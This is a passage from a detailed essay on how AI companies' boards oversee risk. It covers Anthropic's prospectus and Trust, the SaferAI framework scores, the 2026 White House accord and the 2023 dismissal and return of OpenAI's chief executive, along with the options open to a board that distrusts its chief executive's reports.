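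The prospectus, which Anthropic filed in October 2026, also disclosed that the board has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article in The Standard, lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The article doesn't make clear when Anthropic formed the committee or what information it receives. Narasimhan has useful experience running a company that has to prove its products are safe before selling them, but neither man is an AI specialist.

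Other parts of the structure give insiders more influence. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, also chairs the board. The chair of a board usually has a large say in its agenda. She will also sit on the nominations and governance committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors for that role, but the Trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director and could insist on adding items to the agenda.

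The seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company called Founder LLC. Each co-founder has one vote in the company, so any four can direct the whole block. They cannot use it to replace the directors the Trust elects, but Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right on both points, the Trust would be a useful check in ordinary times but might matter least in a serious disagreement where the founders and staff are united against it.

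Outsiders can tell what happened at Anthropic more easily than at OpenAI. Anyone can see whether a Risk Report came out on time. Staff with regular security clearance can read the unredacted version, so hundreds of people might notice if it misdescribed their work. They also have an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the policy. Each year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That should catch a missing briefing, though a misleading one could pass. Williams and Freund's main reservation was that most of this still relies on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

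### Google, Meta and xAI

The frameworks of the other three large developers do much less to support board oversight. Google DeepMind refers updates to its framework to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", which could mean the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, or a group of managers. Meta explains fairly clearly how it decides whether to continue with a model, but a team of senior executives makes the decision. Stelling and colleagues' assessment gave xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, a score of zero for reporting risks to senior management and the board.

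xAI's written commitments may not be the best guide to its conduct. The company committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A written promise to brief directors would have been no easier to enforce, and outsiders would have had more trouble noticing if xAI broke it.

These three companies also differ from OpenAI in who can replace the directors. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. SpaceX's recent share sale concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

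Directors at these companies can still demand documents and vote against a proposal. But a director who opposes the controlling shareholder may not be re-elected, and a board cannot credibly threaten to dismiss a chief executive who can replace its members. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive is the controlling shareholder. Page and Brin control Google and sit on its board, so directors who distrusted Sundar Pichai's account of a model could take their evidence to them. The directors would need to convince only these two, though they may be as committed to the project as Pichai is.

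Founder control could even make executives more candid. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive may withhold information because an informed board is more likely to take over the decision. Zuckerberg runs less risk of that, so he can be more open with his directors. But the information is less useful to them, because although they can advise and warn him, they can stop him only if he agrees.

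Shareholders can't easily make up for this. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings, The Straits Times reported. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. The settlement suggests that courts and regulators can pressure a founder-controlled company, but slowly. If AI speeds up research, a process that takes years will be even less help to a board worried about next month's model.

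In judging such a company, what directors can do without the founder's consent therefore matters as much as the board's right to information. For instance, a founder could agree in advance not to vote against a director for two years after that director formally objects to a release. None of the three companies is known to have such a rule.

### What the SaferAI scores measure

Stelling and colleagues did their assessment for SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, and first published it in December 2025. They graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions, 100 percent for an exemplary answer, and 10, 25, 50,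 75 or 90 percent for anything in between. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

The overall scores are low. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33, and the median was 18. A framework that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score only 54 percent. On governance, it would score 75 percent against a median of 20, the largest gap of the four groups of criteria. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by copying each other.

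| | Board-level risk oversight | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 35% |
| Naver | 90% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or below | 12% |
| Meta | 10% or below | 15% |
| xAI | 10% or below | 16% |

Only three of the twelve companies gave a substantive description of board oversight of risk. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90 percent, Anthropic scored 25 percent, and the other nine scored 10 percent or below. Naver earned its score with a sentence that leaves final decisions to the board or its risk management committee.

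The criterion measures whether a company has a designated committee with real authority, which Anthropic's framework lacked, so the scores don't show that OpenAI's directors were better informed than Anthropic's. Under the version that SaferAI graded, Anthropic's board received both the report on what a model could do and the report on its safeguards, while OpenAI promised only "visibility". Anthropic's framework was therefore better at specifying who receives what. Anthropic also scored 75 percent, far above any other company, for having an oversight body outside the board.

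SaferAI graded written commitments, as Stelling and colleagues say, so a company that ignored its detailed framework would still score well, while one with careful directors would score badly if its framework was short. The scores also involve judgement, particularly in choosing between neighbouring grades. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of one company it assessed, G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

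Some of the texts have changed since SaferAI graded them. It graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. The reports that Anthropic's board used to receive are now part of the Risk Reports, and the Trust has gained the powers set out in version 3.2. Anthropic's new board committee might raise its score for board oversight, but SaferAI counts only what is in the framework, and the committee was disclosed in a prospectus. OpenAI said after the Hugging Face break-in that it was rewriting its safety rules, so the sentence for which it scored 90 percent may change too.

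### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were the five developers above and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it as well. The fourth layer is an independent board committee, which should oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

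This arrangement is better than any of the developers' own texts on one of the five questions. The committee hears from both the people who run the controls and the people who audit them, and the published terms don't require their reports to go through the chief executive. If a company followed it, directors would have two accounts to compare. The duty to see that problems get fixed is also valuable, because a committee that only receives reports can file them without acting.

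The accord is much weaker on the other questions. It sets no reporting interval or required content, so a company could comply with one slide a year that marks everything green. It also creates no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could give the job to its existing audit committee, which might have little time left for AI safety.

The word "independent" also needs checking at each company. OpenAI's safety committee included Sam Altman when the company formed it in 2024, so the committee would have failed the accord's test then. He has since left the committee. At a founder-controlled company, a director who has no job or contract with the company can still owe the seat to the founder's votes.

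Nobody can enforce the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, which also reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with similar principles on corporate governance and outside evaluation.

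The companies could fix the main gaps without waiting for Congress, since they have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could commit to quarterly reports and to sending the auditor's full findings to the committee on the day executives receive them. Quarterly reporting should not be a great burden, because California already requires developers to send the state quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, as Williams and Freund mention in a footnote. Developers would have little reason to object to showing their directors the same reports. Each company could also publish the committee's members and how many times it met without revealing any secrets.

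Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to slow development. An agreement on what directors should read seems less likely to harm competition than one on the pace of development, but a cautious company lawyer might still want to avoid both.

Two of the six signatories are known to have a board committee that could fill the role. OpenAI had one long before the accord. Anthropic's appeared in its prospectus about four weeks after the signing, but the company may have set it up earlier for other reasons. As of November 2026, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia were not known to have announced one. They may have given the task to an existing committee without saying so, but outsiders could not tell whether they had.

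The table below applies the five questions to each developer and shows who can replace its directors. "Not public" means no published text or statement is known to answer the question. The entries for Google, Meta and xAI rely on the companies' 2025 frameworks, so a later revision could change those entries.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who on or above the board oversees AI risk? | Safety and Security Committee | Safety and risk committee; Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unnamed "governance bodies" | Not public; executives decide on models | Not public |
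| What do they receive? | "Visibility into processes"; documents not public | Risk Reports; briefings for the Trust. Committee's papers not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| By when? | Not public | Risk Reports every three to six months; interval of briefings not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| From whom? | Executives; other routes not public | The company; outside reviewers if the Trust asks | Not public | Not public | Not public |
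| Can they demand more? | Yes, and the committee can stop a release | The Trust can request outside review; committee's powers not public | No specific right published | No specific right published | No specific right published |
| Can outsiders tell that it happened? | Rarely, from company statements | Partly, from published reports and a yearly review of procedures | No | No | No |
| Who can replace the directors? | The OpenAI Foundation | The Trust for a majority of seats; mainly the founders for the rest | Page and Brin | Zuckerberg | Musk, through SpaceX |

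## Acting when directors no longer trust the chief executive's account

OpenAI had no controlling founder in November 2023, so its directors could dismiss Sam Altman, and four of the six did. Over the next five days, nearly everyone who made a decision, including the directors, lacked facts that someone else had.

### The case against Altman

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he said it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After several directors left in quick succession, six remained: Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora).

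The outsiders had their own reasons to worry about who sat on the board. In *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath quotes Toner's testimony that Altman emailed the directors in April 2023 to suggest that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest. The board had agreed that directors could not be closely involved with a company training rival models, but D'Angelo's company, Quora, only used other companies' models. Brockman then argued instead that D'Angelo's position was confusing communication inside OpenAI. Altman promised Toner he would raise this with D'Angelo, but she later learned that he had complained only about Quora's product using Anthropic's models. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. The board also could not agree on adding an AI safety expert, and she thought Altman was stalling. One candidate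 was Paul Christiano, who joined three years later.

That autumn Sutskever told the outside directors about his own concerns, and they asked him for screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo, on the first page of which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He also wrote a memo about Brockman. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman.

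Murati's own complaints were milder. She had put some of them in writing in September 2022, apparently for Altman to read. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* quotes her testimony that they were "completely management related". Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported that she also testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. This is a serious criticism, but someone could make it and still want the chief executive to stay. The directors had her evidence in Sutskever's memo but do not seem to have found out what she would say in public.

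### What the directors checked

Sutskever had not checked much of the memo himself. It accused Altman of misreporting what Jason Kwon, another executive, had said about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but Sutskever had not asked Kwon. The memo also repeated a story that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard it from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he had not asked Lightcap either. "It didn't occur to me," he said of checking with several such witnesses. In 2025 he still did not know whether the safety panel had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, and he said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

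The memo suggested that the directors talk to certain other employees, but Sutskever did not know whether they had.

The directors had evidence beyond the memo, though. Under questioning, McCauley confirmed that six incidents had contributed to the decision: the stalled search for a safety expert, the GPT-4 approvals, the test in India, the ChatGPT launch, Altman's claim that she wanted Toner to leave, and his statement about GPT-4 Turbo. In four of these, the directors had either taken part or could compare Altman's account with something they knew. They had heard about the test in India from someone else. Only the GPT-4 Turbo accusation depended on the screenshots.

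So the directors' case was stronger than the memo, but they never put it to Altman. He might have had a good answer about GPT-4 Turbo, and would probably have had a weaker one about why nobody had told them about ChatGPT. By asking, they would have learned his defence before they had to argue against it in public.

### Why they kept it secret

Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

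The others had reason to share this fear. Four votes out of six were enough, but if one of the four changed sides, the vote would tie. Sutskever's vote was not obviously safe. After Toner published an article in October 2023 that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her removal.

Secrecy protected the majority, but it also stopped the directors from finding out how Microsoft would react or whether senior staff would back them. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. The four could perhaps have made their majority safer by first electing another outside director, since with five votes out of seven they could have lost one and still had a majority, but that might have been hard to do quietly.

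### Five days in November

On 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. The next day OpenAI announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know what the others were planning, according to Fortune (2024). He lost his seat and quit the company.

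The directors now had information that everyone else needed. Staff had been given only one vague sentence to explain why their chief executive had gone. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If so, staff were hearing a simple story from the two men and almost nothing from the board.

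Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, did not know the reasons either. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), he denied demanding Altman's return. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back. Both could be right, because an offer to hire all of a company's staff puts pressure on its board even if nobody makes a demand.

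The directors badly misjudged their staff. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal. At a meeting afterward, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the company's mission. A charity's purpose can matter more than its survival, and Sutskever accepted that this could be true in extreme circumstances. But it was a poor answer to people who feared for their jobs and did not know what Altman had done.

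He also testified that Anthropic and the directors discussed a merger that weekend that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He opposed it and recalled that the other directors were more open to it. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board said that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. This explained the objection better than Friday's announcement had, but the board still described no incident that staff could judge for themselves. The directors might have been protecting their sources, since their best documents would have pointed to Murati as one.

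Murati texted Altman that the directors had walked her through their reasons for dismissing him, and that she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision. Toner testified that Murati had wanted the board to "legitimize" the dismissal before she would serve. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising "that she was the wind". She thought Murati could have legitimized the dismissal herself by telling staff how much her own conversations with directors had influenced it.

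That is a fair criticism of Murati, but the directors had made her chief executive without securing her public support. They soon replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati was the first signatory, and Sutskever also signed.

The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. He testified that he would return only if the old directors left and a new board was "stable" and "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on the new board, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer, Altman and Taylor told staff. In an interview that December, summarised by Fortune (2023), Toner said the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to try to make her bring Altman back. She said the directors had meant to strengthen OpenAI.

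### The WilmerHale review

A committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the dismissal. The firm finished in early March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and others.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to the dismissal. It also found that:

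- the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal";
- they had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond;
- they had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company;
- their decision did not come from worries about whether products were safe or secure, how fast OpenAI was developing AI, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.

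The summary also says that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the board's decision and its reasons. This means that the directors gave their real reason. It does not establish that they were right or that Altman had been dishonest, and the summary does not say whether any particular statement of his was true.

The finding about safety seems to conflict with McCauley's list, since four of her six incidents concern safety reviews or safety expertise. The two accounts are compatible if the directors worried about the chief executive misreporting safety checks but did not think any one product was dangerous. For a board whose job is to oversee safety, however, false reports about safety reviews are a safety problem even when the model turns out to be harmless, and the summary's wording makes that easy to miss.

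Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop (2024). He also said that the old directors had acted in good faith. When Toner gave her fuller account in May 2024, he and Summers replied that it hardly mattered whether directors had known about ChatGPT in advance. Neither that reply nor Taylor's remark about trust addresses her main complaint, that directors could not believe what Altman told them. Altman similarly testified that there had been miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

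OpenAI never published the full report. Shivon Zilis, the former director with close ties to Musk, testified that this worried her more than anything else about the affair (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Those ties are a reason to treat her testimony with caution, but the criticism is valid whoever makes it. A company may have good reasons to keep witness interviews private, but WilmerHale could have published a finding on each of the six incidents without naming a witness.

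The timing also weakened the review. The company had rehired Altman 17 days before it hired the lawyers, so a damning report would have forced the new board to reopen the crisis. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and she recalled Taylor saying he had known Altman for a long time. But Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. The review is good evidence about how the old board made its decision, which the published findings criticise in detail, but much weaker evidence about whether Altman misled the directors.

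### What the trial decided

Musk v. Altman made much of this evidence public. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the dismissal because they were relevant to Musk's claims.

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). They did not rule on the merits of his complaint about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Bloomberg Law reported that the dispute was heading to appeal with its core claims untested. Those claims concern the charity's purpose, so even a win for Musk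 would not have proved that Altman misled the directors.

### What a distrustful board can do

A board in this position has at least five options. The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the three months for a full inquiry, which is how long WilmerHale took.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Time | What it would have offered in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | One claim that a record could confirm or refute | Days | The safety panel's file on GPT-4 Turbo and Kwon's account of his advice |
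| Commission an outside inquiry | Several credible allegations, at least one of them checked | Three to six weeks for a few incidents, three months for a full review | Altman's answers, and findings to show staff and Microsoft |
| Appoint an interim overseer | Signs that the chief executive's reports are unreliable | One or two weeks if a candidate is ready | A second account of safety reviews while Altman stayed in charge |
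| Restrict authority | Misreporting in a particular area | One vote | Safety approvals and board appointments out of Altman's hands |
| Dismiss | Evidence that would persuade the people needed to keep the company running | One vote, after weeks of preparation | An end to reliance on Altman, if the dismissal had lasted |

**Demanding documents** should nearly always come first, because it takes little effort and might clear the chief executive. It had already worked at OpenAI. Toner testified that D'Angelo's emailed questions about the Startup Fund had revealed that Altman owned it. Asking for one telling file shows what the directors suspect, but they can hide that request among routine ones, such as a request for every safety approval from the past year.

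**An outside inquiry** gives the chief executive a fair hearing, which is useful even if the directors have already made up their minds. The directors should hire the lawyers themselves, agree beforehand on what they will publish, and begin with the few incidents most likely to decide the matter. In a narrow inquiry in 2023, the lawyers could have interviewed Kwon and Murati, compared the panel's records with Altman's statements, and finally heard his reply. The directors would have had to keep their majority together for the weeks this took, while Altman still ran the company and probably knew about the investigation.

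If AI speeds up research, waiting for an inquiry to finish becomes harder to accept. At three times the 2026 pace of research, models would become nearly five times as capable during a 13-week inquiry. A board that distrusts its chief executive should not leave them in sole control of releases and internal deployment while it waits for the findings.

**An interim overseer** would see the same papers and attend the same meetings as the chief executive, and report to the independent directors. The overseer would not run anything, so staff would keep their leader. But the job needs someone who understands the technology, is hard for executives to mislead, and can start within a week. OpenAI's directors had failed for months to agree on a single safety expert for the board, though with Sutskever's vote they might have appointed an overseer. A board should choose a candidate while it still trusts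 the chief executive, so that the choice does not look like an accusation.

**Restricting authority** may be the option the 2023 board most undervalued. The four directors could have taken Altman and Brockman off the board, required the safety panel to report to the outside directors, and left Altman as chief executive during an inquiry. Altman worked under a similar arrangement after he came back, running OpenAI for more than three months without a board seat. At the start of that period, he told staff that the company had not lost a single employee. The comparison is imperfect because he had just won the dispute and could expect the new directors to be friendlier. In early November he might have resigned over the same terms and taken staff with him. But the directors could then have said that he left to avoid an inquiry, which would have been much easier to explain than dismissing him without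 one.

**Dismissal** does not require proof that would satisfy a court. David Schizer, the nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers hired, testified that a board may properly discharge a chief executive who it finds is not advancing the mission, and WilmerHale accepted that OpenAI's directors had the discretion to dismiss Altman. Making a dismissal last is harder. Before voting, directors need a successor who has agreed to defend the decision, sources who have agreed to what the board will say about them, and two or three incidents they can describe publicly. They should call the main investor shortly before the announcement. Dismissing without an inquiry makes sense if the chief executive is about to do something dangerous that the board cannot otherwise prevent, but nobody has shown that Altman was about to do so.

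Once documents have confirmed at least one serious allegation, most boards would do best to restrict the chief executive's authority and open an inquiry at the same meeting. They can still dismiss the chief executive later, with the inquiry's findings to support the decision. If a board reverses a dismissal, most of its directors will probably lose their seats, as happened at OpenAI.

### Would better information have changed the result?

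Sharing what the directors knew with everyone might not have kept Altman out. The best evidence is that Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter calling for his return, though hardly anyone at OpenAI knew the case against him better. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati had supplied most of its screenshots. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". Murati also thought the company might fall apart, and criticised the board for a process that people could not trust.

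Employees also had a lot of money at stake. As Microsoft discussed hiring them, Lightcap wrote that paying them for their OpenAI equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Good Morning America reported a workforce of about 800, so the lower figure averages roughly $31 million per person, although senior staff surely held far more than junior ones. That equity could become worthless if OpenAI collapsed, and following Altman to Microsoft might have saved at least part of its value. Money was probably not the only motive, since many employees seem to have been loyal to Altman, and Sutskever said he was not worried about his own shares. But a detailed account of the GPT-4 approvals would not have changed how much money employees could lose.

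Microsoft could make leaving a realistic choice for OpenAI's staff. It could offer jobs, computing power and, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, rights to all OpenAI's technology short of artificial general intelligence. An early explanation from the board might have made Nadella slower to take Altman's side, but Microsoft would still have had $13 billion invested in a company whose staff were threatening to leave.

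Better information could have helped in two other ways. If the directors had known how staff and Microsoft would react, they might have restricted Altman's authority instead of dismissing him, or spent longer preparing. And if employees had read the findings of a fair inquiry before they were asked to sign a letter, fewer might have signed. Murati's objection to the process suggests that she, at least, might have been easier to persuade. It is unclear whether that would have been enough to keep Altman out, but Shear would have had findings to share with the staff.

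A board that wants to be able to dismiss the chief executive in practice therefore has to reduce what other people lose when it does so. It could ask a major investor to agree not to recruit the company's staff for 90 days after a change of chief executive. It could also ensure planned employee share sales go ahead whoever runs the company. An investor has little reason to accept such a term during a crisis, so the board should ask for it in the next funding round, while the investor still wants something from the company.
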